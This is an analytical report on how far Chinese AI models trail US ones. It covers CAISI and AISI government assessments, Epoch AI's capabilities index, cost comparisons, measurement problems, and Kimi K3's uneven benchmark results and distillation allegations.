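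CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model correctly. This is good evidence against a faulty installation but weaker evidence about the agent tests, because GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test that does not involve the scaffold or the token limits.

The weights are harder to defend as neutral. CAISI weighted the five domains equally and split each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. Among the nine benchmarks in the table, ARC-AGI-2 therefore counts for 20% and each mathematics test for less than 7%. Simple averages of the published scores are cruder than CAISI's ratings, but they show how much such choices matter.

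| How the scores are weighted | GPT-5.5's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Five domains equally | 20 |
| Nine benchmarks equally | 14 |
| Only science and mathematics | 4 |
| Only cyber, software and abstract reasoning | 31 |

Equal weighting is reasonable for an agency with no particular use in mind, but it does not reflect how often people do each kind of task or how much the tasks are worth. A school that wants a mathematics tutor would need different rows of this table from a company that wants to automate software maintenance.

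### Cost per task

CAISI also compared what the models cost to run. It first looked for US models that did not perform significantly worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on public benchmarks and did not cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini qualified, and its rating of 749 was too close to DeepSeek's 800 to rank the two with confidence.

DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. In September 2025, CAISI had found DeepSeek's models behind US ones on both cost and performance, according to MeriTalk, so the cost comparison had turned in DeepSeek's favour within eight months.

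Cost per task is more useful than price per token because models use different amounts of text to solve the same problem. Developers also charge less for cached input, which is text that their service has recently processed. CAISI used these prices per million tokens:

| | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

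Summarizing a long document, with 100,000 tokens of new input and 2,000 of output, would cost about 18 cents with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 8 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. An agent task with 100,000 tokens of new input, 2 million of cached input and 50,000 of output would cost about 38 cents with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 45 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. If DeepSeek V4 Pro needed 30% more tokens of every kind to finish the same agent task, it would cost about 49 cents, again more than GPT-5.4 mini.

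CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so the figures leave out money spent on failed attempts. It also excluded both held-out benchmarks, PortBench because the cost method could not yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini. The comparison shows that DeepSeek V4 Pro was often cheaper for tasks that a small US model could also do, but it gives no prices for tasks that only GPT-5.5 could solve.

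### GLM-5.2 and later assessments

In July 2026 CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on June 16. Overall, the model matched GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which put it about six months behind. On cyber tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which put it about four months behind.

The scores give little evidence that the fall in the lag from eight months to six reflects rapid progress by Chinese developers. On the seven benchmarks outside cyber that both models took, the newer model, GLM-5.2, was always within about two percentage points of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it scored slightly lower on PortBench. Two months had passed between the tests, so a model equal to DeepSeek V4 Pro would have been about ten months behind. GLM-5.2 did better on hacking challenges, scoring 39% against an estimated 32% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The July assessment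 also added a cyber benchmark and dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of DeepSeek V4 Pro's weakest tests, and these changes probably account for part of the shorter lag.

The four-month lag in cyber can also be misleading, because it coincided with a very large gap in scores. On ExploitBench, where models build attacks on known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. US models had improved so quickly in the spring that a model only four months behind could have well under half the leader's score.

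For those scores, CAISI ran the US models without their system-level safeguards, the filters around a model that block dangerous requests, so the scores do not show what the publicly available US products can do. CAISI left in place the models' trained tendency to refuse. In a separate test of safeguards on ten ExploitBench tasks, it used the public versions of the US models, and GLM-5.2 never refused to continue. The gap in maximum ability can therefore be much wider than the gap in what an ordinary user, or an attacker without special access, can get a model to do.

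In one respect, CAISI took care to show the Chinese model at its best. It used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. The prompt, an instruction about how to format the answer, made more difference than the choice between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which scored less than two points apart on these tests.

AISI, the British institute, also found that GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6 on its narrower cyber tasks. That agreement is evidence against a purely American bias, although the two institutes cooperate and published a joint test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in the summer.

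After the joint test of Kimi K3, CAISI assessed GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that on September 17 CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and reached a similar view of the model's skill. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Barry placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading closed models.

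By early December 2026, NIST's list of the centre's publications contained no assessment of a newer Chinese model. The assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 dealt with cyber capabilities, so the centre's latest estimate of the overall lag was still the six months it gave for GLM-5.2.

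## Epoch AI's single scale for all models

CAISI runs its own tests on a small set of benchmarks. Epoch AI gives each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), by combining results from dozens of benchmarks, including figures from developers and independent leaderboards. The finding that Chinese models have trailed US ones by seven months on average is based on the ECI.

### Joining tests that few models share

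No single benchmark can track AI progress for long, because models from 2023 fail nearly every problem on the hardest recent tests, while recent models solve nearly every problem on tests from 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by linking benchmarks through models tested on several of them. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Google DeepMind, whose Gemini models appear in the data, funded the work.

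The method resembles CAISI's item response theory, but it works with a model's average score on a whole benchmark instead of its result on each task:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, like θ and δ in CAISI's formula. The slope α, which CAISI's one-parameter version lacks, determines how quickly scores rise with capability.

Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 0.1. A model from 2024 scores 90% on the easy one, which puts the model 22 points above that benchmark's difficulty. It scores 20% on the hard one, which puts it 14 points below. The hard benchmark is therefore 36 points harder. If a model from 2023 scores 50% on the easy benchmark and a model from 2026 scores 50% on the hard one, the newer model is 36 points ahead, even though the two have no benchmark in common.

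Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two real benchmarks of equal difficulty, ARC-AGI and WeirdML. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. The same 10-point gap between two countries would therefore look more than twice as large on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML.

As on Arena, the zero point is arbitrary, so a percentage gap between two models would be meaningless. The size of a unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every capability and difficulty and halving the slopes would leave all predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them.

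Points can be converted into time, but only roughly. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Earlier kinds of models had improved by 6 points a year, so a 7-point gap represented more than a year of progress then and represents about six months now.

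### Reading off the lag

For each day, Epoch AI takes the score of the best Chinese model and finds the last day on which the best US model scored no higher. The time since then is the lag. Scores within one point of each other count as equal.

China's lag drops when a Chinese model matches an old US record, then grows by a day every day until the next such release. The longest lag, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first reached the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The shortest was four months, and the average from 2023 to late 2025 was seven months.

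The table below applies the same rule to newer scores, from Epoch AI's data of September 1, 2026. The fourth column gives the first US model that scored more than one point higher.

| Start of period | Best Chinese model | Score | First better US model | Lag in months, start to end of period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | o3-pro, June 2025 | 6.7 to 7.6 |
| January 27 | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 5.7 to 7.8 |
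| March 31 | Qwen 3.6 Plus, later GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 | 149.4 to 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 4.4 to 6.0 |
| May 19 | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 5.2 to 7.1 |
| July 16 | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 to 5.9 |

The lag averaged about six months over these eight months, slightly less than the earlier figure of seven. It fell from nearly eight months on March 30 to little more than four the next day. On September 1 the best US model, Claude Fable 5, had 162.5 points, about 5 more than Kimi K3.

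The one-point rule can also change the measured lag a lot. Kimi K3 scored 1.2 points below GPT-5.4 Pro, so it did not count as a match. If it had scored 0.3 points higher, it would have matched, and the lag on its release day would have been 2.8 months instead of 4.4.

CAISI's test matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5, and Epoch AI's scale also rates the two models equal, with DeepSeek V4 Pro at 149.2 points. The estimates of how far it trails the US differ only because they count from different dates. CAISI counted from GPT-5's release and got eight months. Epoch AI's rule counts from the release of the next better US model, GPT-5 Pro, and gives six and a half months.

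### The margin of error in months

Some scores are very uncertain. Epoch AI's earlier table gave Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, a score of 145.3 with a 90% interval from 139.8 to 153.2. At 14 points a year, that interval covers more than 11 months of progress. It runs from 10 points below GPT-5, the best US model at the time, to 3 points above it. A year later the interval was even wider, from 140.5 to 157.8, or nearly 15 months of progress.

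Most leading models have narrower intervals. Kimi K3's runs from 154.7 to 159.7. If the US scores were exact, Kimi K3 would have been between 2.8 and 5.3 months behind the US on release.

China's estimated lag in late 2025 would have been about the same without Qwen3-Max. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, an open-weight model that Alibaba had released two months earlier, had almost the same score in the earlier table, with an interval from 141.9 to 148.4.

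Published scores also change, because Epoch AI estimates all models and benchmarks together. In November 2026 Epoch AI replaced its original fitting procedure with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for every quantity. The September scores come from the older procedure, so recalculating them could move the lags in the table by a few weeks or more.

### One dimension or several

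A single scale assumes that a model that is better at one thing is better at everything. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false and chose it for simplicity. The scale still predicts scores fairly well, accounting on average for 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores.

But the errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the two companies have different priorities.

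Rankings on different benchmarks also tend to agree. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

These correlations support a comparison of countries less than they seem to. Height and reading skill are strongly correlated among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age, but the correlation is weak among ten-year-olds. Similarly, a model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at almost everything, and Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering long periods show higher correlations for this reason. The best US and Chinese models of the same month are like children of the same age, so the correlations between their benchmark scores may be much weaker.

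Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for further dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first component, general capability, accounted for about half of the variation. The second was only borderline significant. Models at one end of the second component were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five most extreme of these were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five at the other end were all from OpenAI.

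The clearest second dimension therefore separates two American companies. No Chinese model appears at either extreme, so the extremes give no reason to think that the countries differ on this dimension, though they might still differ on average. In CAISI's test, DeepSeek V4 Pro was better than Claude Opus 4.6 at mathematics and worse at software and hacking tasks, which would place it nearer the OpenAI end. But that is only one model, and GPT-5.5 was also better than Opus 4.6 at mathematics.

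Other researchers disagree about the number of dimensions. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023. Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilic found a single general factor. The result depends partly on which tests go into the analysis, because no statistical method can detect differences between models in a skill that no benchmark covers.

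The choice of tests affects the index too. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. They also think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. If Chinese models are relatively strong in mathematics, as DeepSeek V4 Pro was, the index would show a smaller national gap than an index with more agent tasks would.

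What a national lag means depends on why one dimension captures so much. Epoch AI's article on Claudiness describes two possible explanations. A single underlying ability may make models better at everything, in which case a lag measured on some tasks should apply to others. Or developers may invest in each skill separately, and the skills rise together only because customers want all of them. In that case, China could be two months behind in one field and a year behind in another, and the average would be a poor guide to either. The article leans slightly towards the second explanation, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

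Epoch AI now also calculates scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 160. If most Chinese models had a higher mathematics score than general score, and most US models did not, that would be good evidence of a national specialty. The domain scores cannot show whether mathematics is advancing faster than software engineering, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same pace.

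### Measurement invariance

A test can also favour one group even if it measures only one ability. This is a risk for international school surveys such as PISA, which the OECD uses to compare the skills of 15-year-olds, because they set the same questions in many languages and cultures.

A mathematics question about baseball averages may favour pupils from a country where children grow up with the sport. If 60% of them answer correctly, compared with 45% of equally able pupils from another country, the question violates measurement invariance, which requires pupils of equal ability to have the same chance of answering correctly in both countries. A lower average score in one country would not in itself be a violation, since its pupils may know less mathematics. Analysts therefore compare pupils with the same overall score, and they can drop such a question or estimate a separate difficulty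 for it in each country.

For AI models, this would mean adding a term to the formula:

expected score = σ(α(C − D − d)),

where d is the extra difficulty that a benchmark has for Chinese models. Measurement invariance holds if d is zero for every benchmark. If d is 5 on one benchmark and −5 on another, a Chinese model and a US model with equal ECIs will have predictably different scores on both.

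This check cannot detect an advantage that is the same on every benchmark. If d were −5 on all of them, for instance because Chinese developers had prepared their models for each one, the method would assign every Chinese model 5 extra points of capability, which is more than four months of progress. Only a test from outside the collection, which nobody could have prepared for, would reveal the error.

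DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini allow a rough check because their ECIs are almost identical, at 149.2 and 149.3. In CAISI's tests, the Chinese model's odds of solving a task were about 1.1 times the US model's on the held-out software benchmark PortBench, but 3.6 times on the mathematics test OTIS-AIME. The second figure is only weak evidence of a violation, because it comes from scores of 97% and 90% on 30 problems, a difference of about two problems. With only one model from each country, the check also can't separate a difference between countries from a difference between companies.

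gleech carried out a larger test with the 2024 and 2025 editions of an exam that were equally hard for humans. Chinese models lost 21% of their score on the newer edition and Western models 10%. This is what one would expect if Chinese developers had relied more on the older questions. A difference of this size would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Many of the models were also far from the frontier, although the result was similar for the top models alone. A further problem is that the Chinese group consists largely of open-weight models, so the exam may have separated open models from closed ones.

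### Testing in Chinese and English

Language is the problem here that most resembles those in the school surveys. Most of the well-known benchmarks in the index are in English. This should matter little for competition mathematics, where problems are often mostly notation, but more for tests of knowledge, law or writing.

The right comparison would give the same models the same tasks in both English and Chinese. Suppose a US model scores 80% in English and 76% in Chinese, and a Chinese model scores 75% in both. The US lead is then 5 points in English and 1 in Chinese. Both figures are correct, but the 4-point difference between them is due to language, not reasoning ability. The translation has to be good, since an awkward one would make the Chinese version harder for every model.

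Rankings from Chinese evaluators alone cannot isolate the effect of a test's language. SuperCLUE concentrates on tests in Chinese, and OpenCompass, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes benchmarks in Chinese and English. If a Chinese model ranks higher on one of them than on an American index, the cause may be the language, or it may be differences in subjects, dates or model settings. Measuring the effect of language requires translated versions of the same questions.

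### China's lag or open models' lag?

Because country and release policy overlap so closely, China's lag might be a lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models, measured between January 1 and May 28, 2026, is four months. That looks much shorter than China's seven months, but the two figures cover different periods and are based on different rules.

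For the four-month figure, Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed model was clearly better, after allowing for statistical error. When it required the open model to score higher, the lag grew to six months. China's lag over the same five months, calculated with the one-point rule and the September scores, was also about six months. The similarity is unsurprising because Chinese models held the open-weight record for most of the period, so the two calculations largely compare the same models.

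A table that covers both countries and both release policies is more informative. It shows the best model for each combination of country and policy at the end of April 2026, with the September scores.

| | Best closed model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | Gemma 4 31B, 142.4 |
| China | Qwen 3.6 Plus, 149.4 | Kimi K2.6, 151.0 |

The United States led by 12 points among closed models, but China led by nearly 9 among open-weight models. Closed models were far ahead of open-weight ones in the United States and slightly behind them in China.

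The most likely explanation is that the labels mean different things in the two countries. Leading US companies keep their best models closed and release smaller ones openly, such as Gemma 4 31B, while the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and DeepSeek release their main models openly. The right-hand column therefore compares a US company's secondary model with a Chinese company's main one, which overstates China's strength. Comparing Kimi K2.6 with a typical closed Chinese model would similarly overstate the benefits of openness.

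Comparing models trained with similar amounts of computation removes part of this problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking are both open-weight and came out within two weeks of each other in the summer of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that each took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train. The Chinese model scored 144.8 and the US model 140.7. This single pair suggests that Chinese developers were not behind in how much capability they got from a given amount of computation. The match is imperfect because Alibaba's model has about twice as many parameters.

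The index may also overrate open models. Epoch AI sees some evidence that their developers optimise more aggressively for public benchmarks, which would make the gap to closed models look smaller than it is. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. But private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often keep their questions secret by running open Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where faulty installations can lower the scores slightly, according to the same analysis.

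To separate the effect of country from that of release policy, researchers would need to compare closed Chinese models with closed US models, and open Chinese models with open US models, at similar training budgets and on private tests with reliable hosting. They would need several models in each of the four groups, because otherwise one company's habits could be mistaken for a national trait. Companies that release both open and closed models, such as Alibaba, are especially useful because researchers can compare the two types within one company.

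Even this design would not show what causes the gap. Publishing a model's weights does not make it less capable. NDTV reported in 2026 that Alibaba planned to release the weights of Qwen3.8 Max after showing a preview, which would move the same model from one column of the table to the other. A company may also choose open release because it is behind and needs to attract users. If so, comparing only open models with each other would hide part of the lag the comparison is meant to measure. The most direct solution is to compare each developer's best finished model, whatever its release policy, but this would require access to unreleased models.

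## Kimi K3: one model, several verdicts

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and released its weights later that month. By then, testers had ranked it first in the world at building web pages, and the US and British governments had found it far behind US models at hacking.

### Moonshot's results and the press reaction

*Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's launch announcement, compares the model with US rivals on 35 benchmarks. K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, on 30 of them, and higher than the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12.

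| Type of benchmark | Number | K3 ahead of Opus 4.8 | K3 ahead of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Agent tasks | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Vision | 12 | 12 | 3 |

Counting wins treats narrow and wide margins the same. K3 beat Fable 5 by 0.1 points on a spreadsheet test and lost by almost ten points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. Five benchmarks also appear twice, once with tools and once without, so the 35 results come from 30 different tests.

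The testing conditions varied too. Moonshot mostly ran K3 in its own coding program and took many of its rivals' scores from public leaderboards. The choice of program hardly mattered on DeepSWE, a software benchmark, where K3 scored 67.5 in Moonshot's program and 67.3 in another. In at least one test, Opus 4.8, an older model, took over whenever Fable 5 refused a request, so Fable 5's score partly reflects Opus 4.8's performance.

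scaling01 points out that Moonshot's list contains no cyber benchmarks, no tests on very long texts and no serious mathematics. Moonshot did not claim overall leadership. Its announcement places K3 behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and admits a "noticeable gap in user experience".

K3 also took first place on Arena's WebDev board, where people vote on web pages that models have built. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* puts K3's rating at 1,678 and Fable 5's at 1,634. That 44-point lead, which means winning about 56% of votes, is roughly the same size as the US lead in everyday chat that Stanford HAI had called "effectively closed". Axios cited the WebDev result as evidence that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone."

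Other rankings were less favourable. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 57 points on its Intelligence Index, which put it third behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. scaling01 converted several results into lags.

| Yardstick | K3's position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Arena's WebDev board | First |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | About 1.5 months behind |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind |
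| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Still below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model |

Axios's headline fits the first row, and scaling01's conclusion that China had not caught up fits the last two. A web developer and a mathematician could have reached opposite views of K3 even if both relied on accurate results.

### The UK-US cyber assessment

On July 23 AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of K3's cyber capabilities, based on two tests. The first was ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome, which covers 41 known flaws. K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The US models reached the most severe level of attack on an average of 20 flaws, and K3 reached it on none.

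CAISI had reported 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview on this benchmark in its assessment of GLM-5.2. The higher US figure probably reflects stronger models more than a change in the test, since GLM-5.2's score rose by only about three points.

The second test simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading US models step 28.5. The steps differ in difficulty, so the ratio between these averages does not measure relative ability. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts and reached about step 15 on average in the other nine. The two best US models completed all the steps in six and seven of ten attempts. The simulated network has no active defenders, which makes it easier to attack than a well-protected real one.

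CAISI and AISI called the results preliminary. K3's hosting limited which tests they could run. K3's overall cyber rating comes from ExploitBench alone, while other models' ratings cover more kinds of task. The US models ran without their system-level safeguards, as in CAISI's test of GLM-5.2.

The joint assessment did not give K3's lag in months. The British estimate of four to seven months comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like closed models from four months earlier and DeepSeek V4 Pro like one from five months earlier. On the network exercise, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and was not at the cyber frontier even then. The upper end of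 the range therefore applies to GLM-5.2 and understates how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags on long tasks.

AISI warns that it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance, which can involve better prompts, a scaffold suited to the model or further training. Its token limits, like CAISI's, also ignored price. One full attempt at the network exercise cost about $85 with the US model Claude Opus 4.6, about 70 times the estimated $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

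### Why K3 was strong in some fields and weak in others

Limited computing power is one possible explanation, though K3 is a large model. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, while scaling01 infers from remarks by the head of the coding company Cursor that Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion. Size only partly determines how much computing power training takes, and Moonshot had not disclosed K3's training data or methods at launch, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. A shortage of chips would help explain why K3 trailed Fable 5 overall. It would not explain why K3 beat Fable 5 at building web pages but did so badly at cyberattacks, unless the shortage forced Moonshot to choose which skills to train.

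Moonshot seems to have made such a choice. It says K3's training particularly emphasized long, difficult tasks, and most of the examples in its announcement involve writing code. The company had its own use for this skill, because an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on AI chips.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced on October 23, shows how quickly such a profile can change. It is K3 with further post-training, the stage that builds specific skills on top of a finished base model. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) compares the two models on tests by Artificial Analysis.

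| Test | K3 | K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding agents) | 13% | 67% |
| Cyber Index | 41% | 64% |
| AutomationBench-AA (office software) | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 47% | 52% |
| CritPt (research physics) | 23% | 25% |

Three months of work produced large gains on agent tasks and small ones on expert knowledge and physics. K3's weakness in cyber was therefore at least partly due to its training rather than a fixed limit of the model. But the Cyber Index is a different test from ExploitBench, so K3.1 Pro may still be far behind at building attacks.

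### The distillation allegations

A developer distils a stronger model by sending it many prompts and training its own model on the best answers. Using the stronger model to grade the weaker one's answers can also count as distillation, according to scaling01. The weaker model learns only from what the stronger model will output.

Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable, The Decoder reported. He also alleged that the company had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are under US export controls. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of collecting millions of exchanges with its models. Neither The Decoder nor Axios includes a reply from Moonshot. Beijing Fabu's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, on the city government's website, describes K3's architecture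 as "self-developed", which does not address the accusation about training data.

The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain K3's uneven results. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced cyberattacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see plenty of code but little hacking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that these two later versions are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

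This explanation is plausible but doesn't account for some results. K3 was also weak on FrontierMath, and the safeguards that Anthropic describes do not cover mathematics. Fable 5 had been public for only 37 days when Moonshot announced K3, so its answers could have influenced only the last stage of training, although older Claude models were available earlier. K3.1 Pro's higher cyber score suggests that Moonshot could improve at cyber tasks despite the filters. An emphasis on coding fits more of the results than distillation does, but both may have played a part, since a developer that wants a good coding model may collect code written by another model.

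scaling01 thinks that distillation accounts for some of the progress of Chinese models but that nobody outside the companies knows how much. The blogger notes that leading Chinese developers have gained points on the Artificial Analysis index faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025. That would fit large-scale distillation, but also the general advantage of followers, who can see which directions have already worked.

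Moonshot has also published technical advances that it could not have obtained by copying another model's answers, because answers do not reveal a model's internal design. One is Kimi Delta Attention, which reduces the memory and computation a model needs to process long texts. Another, Attention Residuals, lets each layer of the network draw selectively on earlier layers instead of adding them all up equally. Moonshot says that these and other changes made training K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as training its predecessor, Kimi K2. That figure does not show how Moonshot's efficiency compares with that of US developers. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that the company released a technical report and parts of its software along with the weights, so outsiders can examine much of the work.

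### Is a distilled capability the same capability?

For someone who needs a working program, it makes no difference whether a model learned to write it from human examples or from Claude. If K3 solves the same tasks as Fable 5 under the same conditions, it is equally capable at those tasks.

A distilled skill may be narrower, however. A student model that has seen 100,000 good answers may have learned the method behind them or mainly the patterns that recur in them, and only a test on unfamiliar tasks can show which. One such test is AA-Briefcase, a private set of long office projects, on which Artificial Analysis ranked K3 second only to Fable 5. K3 could not have memorised these tasks, so its skill at this kind of work extends beyond public benchmarks, whether or not it was distilled.

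Shared mistakes would be better evidence of where a skill came from. Suppose two models miss the same 100 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. If their errors are unrelated and every wrong option is equally likely, they will choose the same wrong option about 33 times. If they agree 70 times, their errors probably have a common source. Models trained on the same websites also share errors, so researchers would have to compare this rate of agreement with the rate for pairs of models that have no suspected connection.

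Researchers could test The Decoder's explanation. If K3 learned mainly from a public model with safeguards, it should be unusually weak in the parts of biology that the safeguards block, but not in neighbouring parts that they allow. Moonshot's announcement contains no biology results.

The origin of a model's skills matters more when comparing countries than it does to a user. People often treat a model's score as evidence that its country could produce the next advance. A developer that depends on distillation can come close to the leader's public models, but it would slow down if the leader stopped releasing them or cut off its access. K3's score alone cannot show how much Moonshot depends on others. A better test would be whether Moonshot's models kept improving at the same pace after it lost access to the leader's new models.

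### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the changing index

On October 26, Park (2026), in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, reported that K3.1 Pro had come within 3 points of the best US model on the Artificial Analysis index. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind. The gap had widened to 12 points on October 27, when Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of the index, so the two reports do not show that American developers pulled away in the six weeks between them.

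| Date | Index version | Best US score | K3.1 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 26 | 4.3 | 58 | 55 | 3 |
| October 27 | 5 | 58 | 46 | 12 |
| Early December | 5.0.1 | 65 | 46 to 47 | 18 to 19 |

Version 5 is a weighted average of nine tests, with knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each given a quarter of the weight. Artificial Analysis dropped three tests, added two and revised three others. One of the dropped tests covered office work, on which K3.1 Pro had been almost level with Claude Opus 5.5, the overall leader in October.

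| Test | Weight | Opus 5.5 | K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | at most 28% | at least 2.7 points |
| CritPt v2, hard questions | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |

These four tests, all new or revised, account for about 11 of the 12 points. But K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which stayed in the index, and Franzen reports that it was slightly ahead of Opus 5.5 on two of the other tests that stayed.

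Artificial Analysis had been adding private tests since September "to prevent gaming", as it wrote when it announced version 4.2. In version 5, tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the weight. The two largest contributions, from Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, come from tests outside that 60%, and K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 on AutomationBench-AA, which is private. These results are evidence against the inference that K3.1 Pro had been trained for the old public tests and that the private ones revealed this.

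HLE-Diamond is a refined 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam. Opus 5.5 led K3.1 Pro by 61% to 52% on the original, but on the new version Opus 5.5 scored higher and K3.1 Pro much lower. K3.1 Pro may have benefited from exposure to the older questions, but the new version's different mix of subjects and fewer faulty questions could also explain the change. The gap on Terminal-Bench-Science is less puzzling, because Moonshot's own launch results already showed K3.1 Pro 25 points behind Opus 5.5 there.

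The original K3 had not changed, but its score also fell, from 57 in July to 44 in October, as Artificial Analysis replaced tests in its index. The July index used Terminal-Bench 2.1, on which K3 scored 88% in Moonshot's own test, and the October index used Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which it scored 13%. Scores from different versions of the index therefore cannot show whether a model or a country has improved.

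The gap later widened when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the model 65 points, which put K3.1 Pro 18 to 19 points behind the best US model by early December. EconoTimes' figure of 11 to 12 points does not include this release and matches the gap to October's leader. Of the total increase in the gap since October 26, about 9 points came from the new index and 6 to 7 from Claude Fable 5.2.

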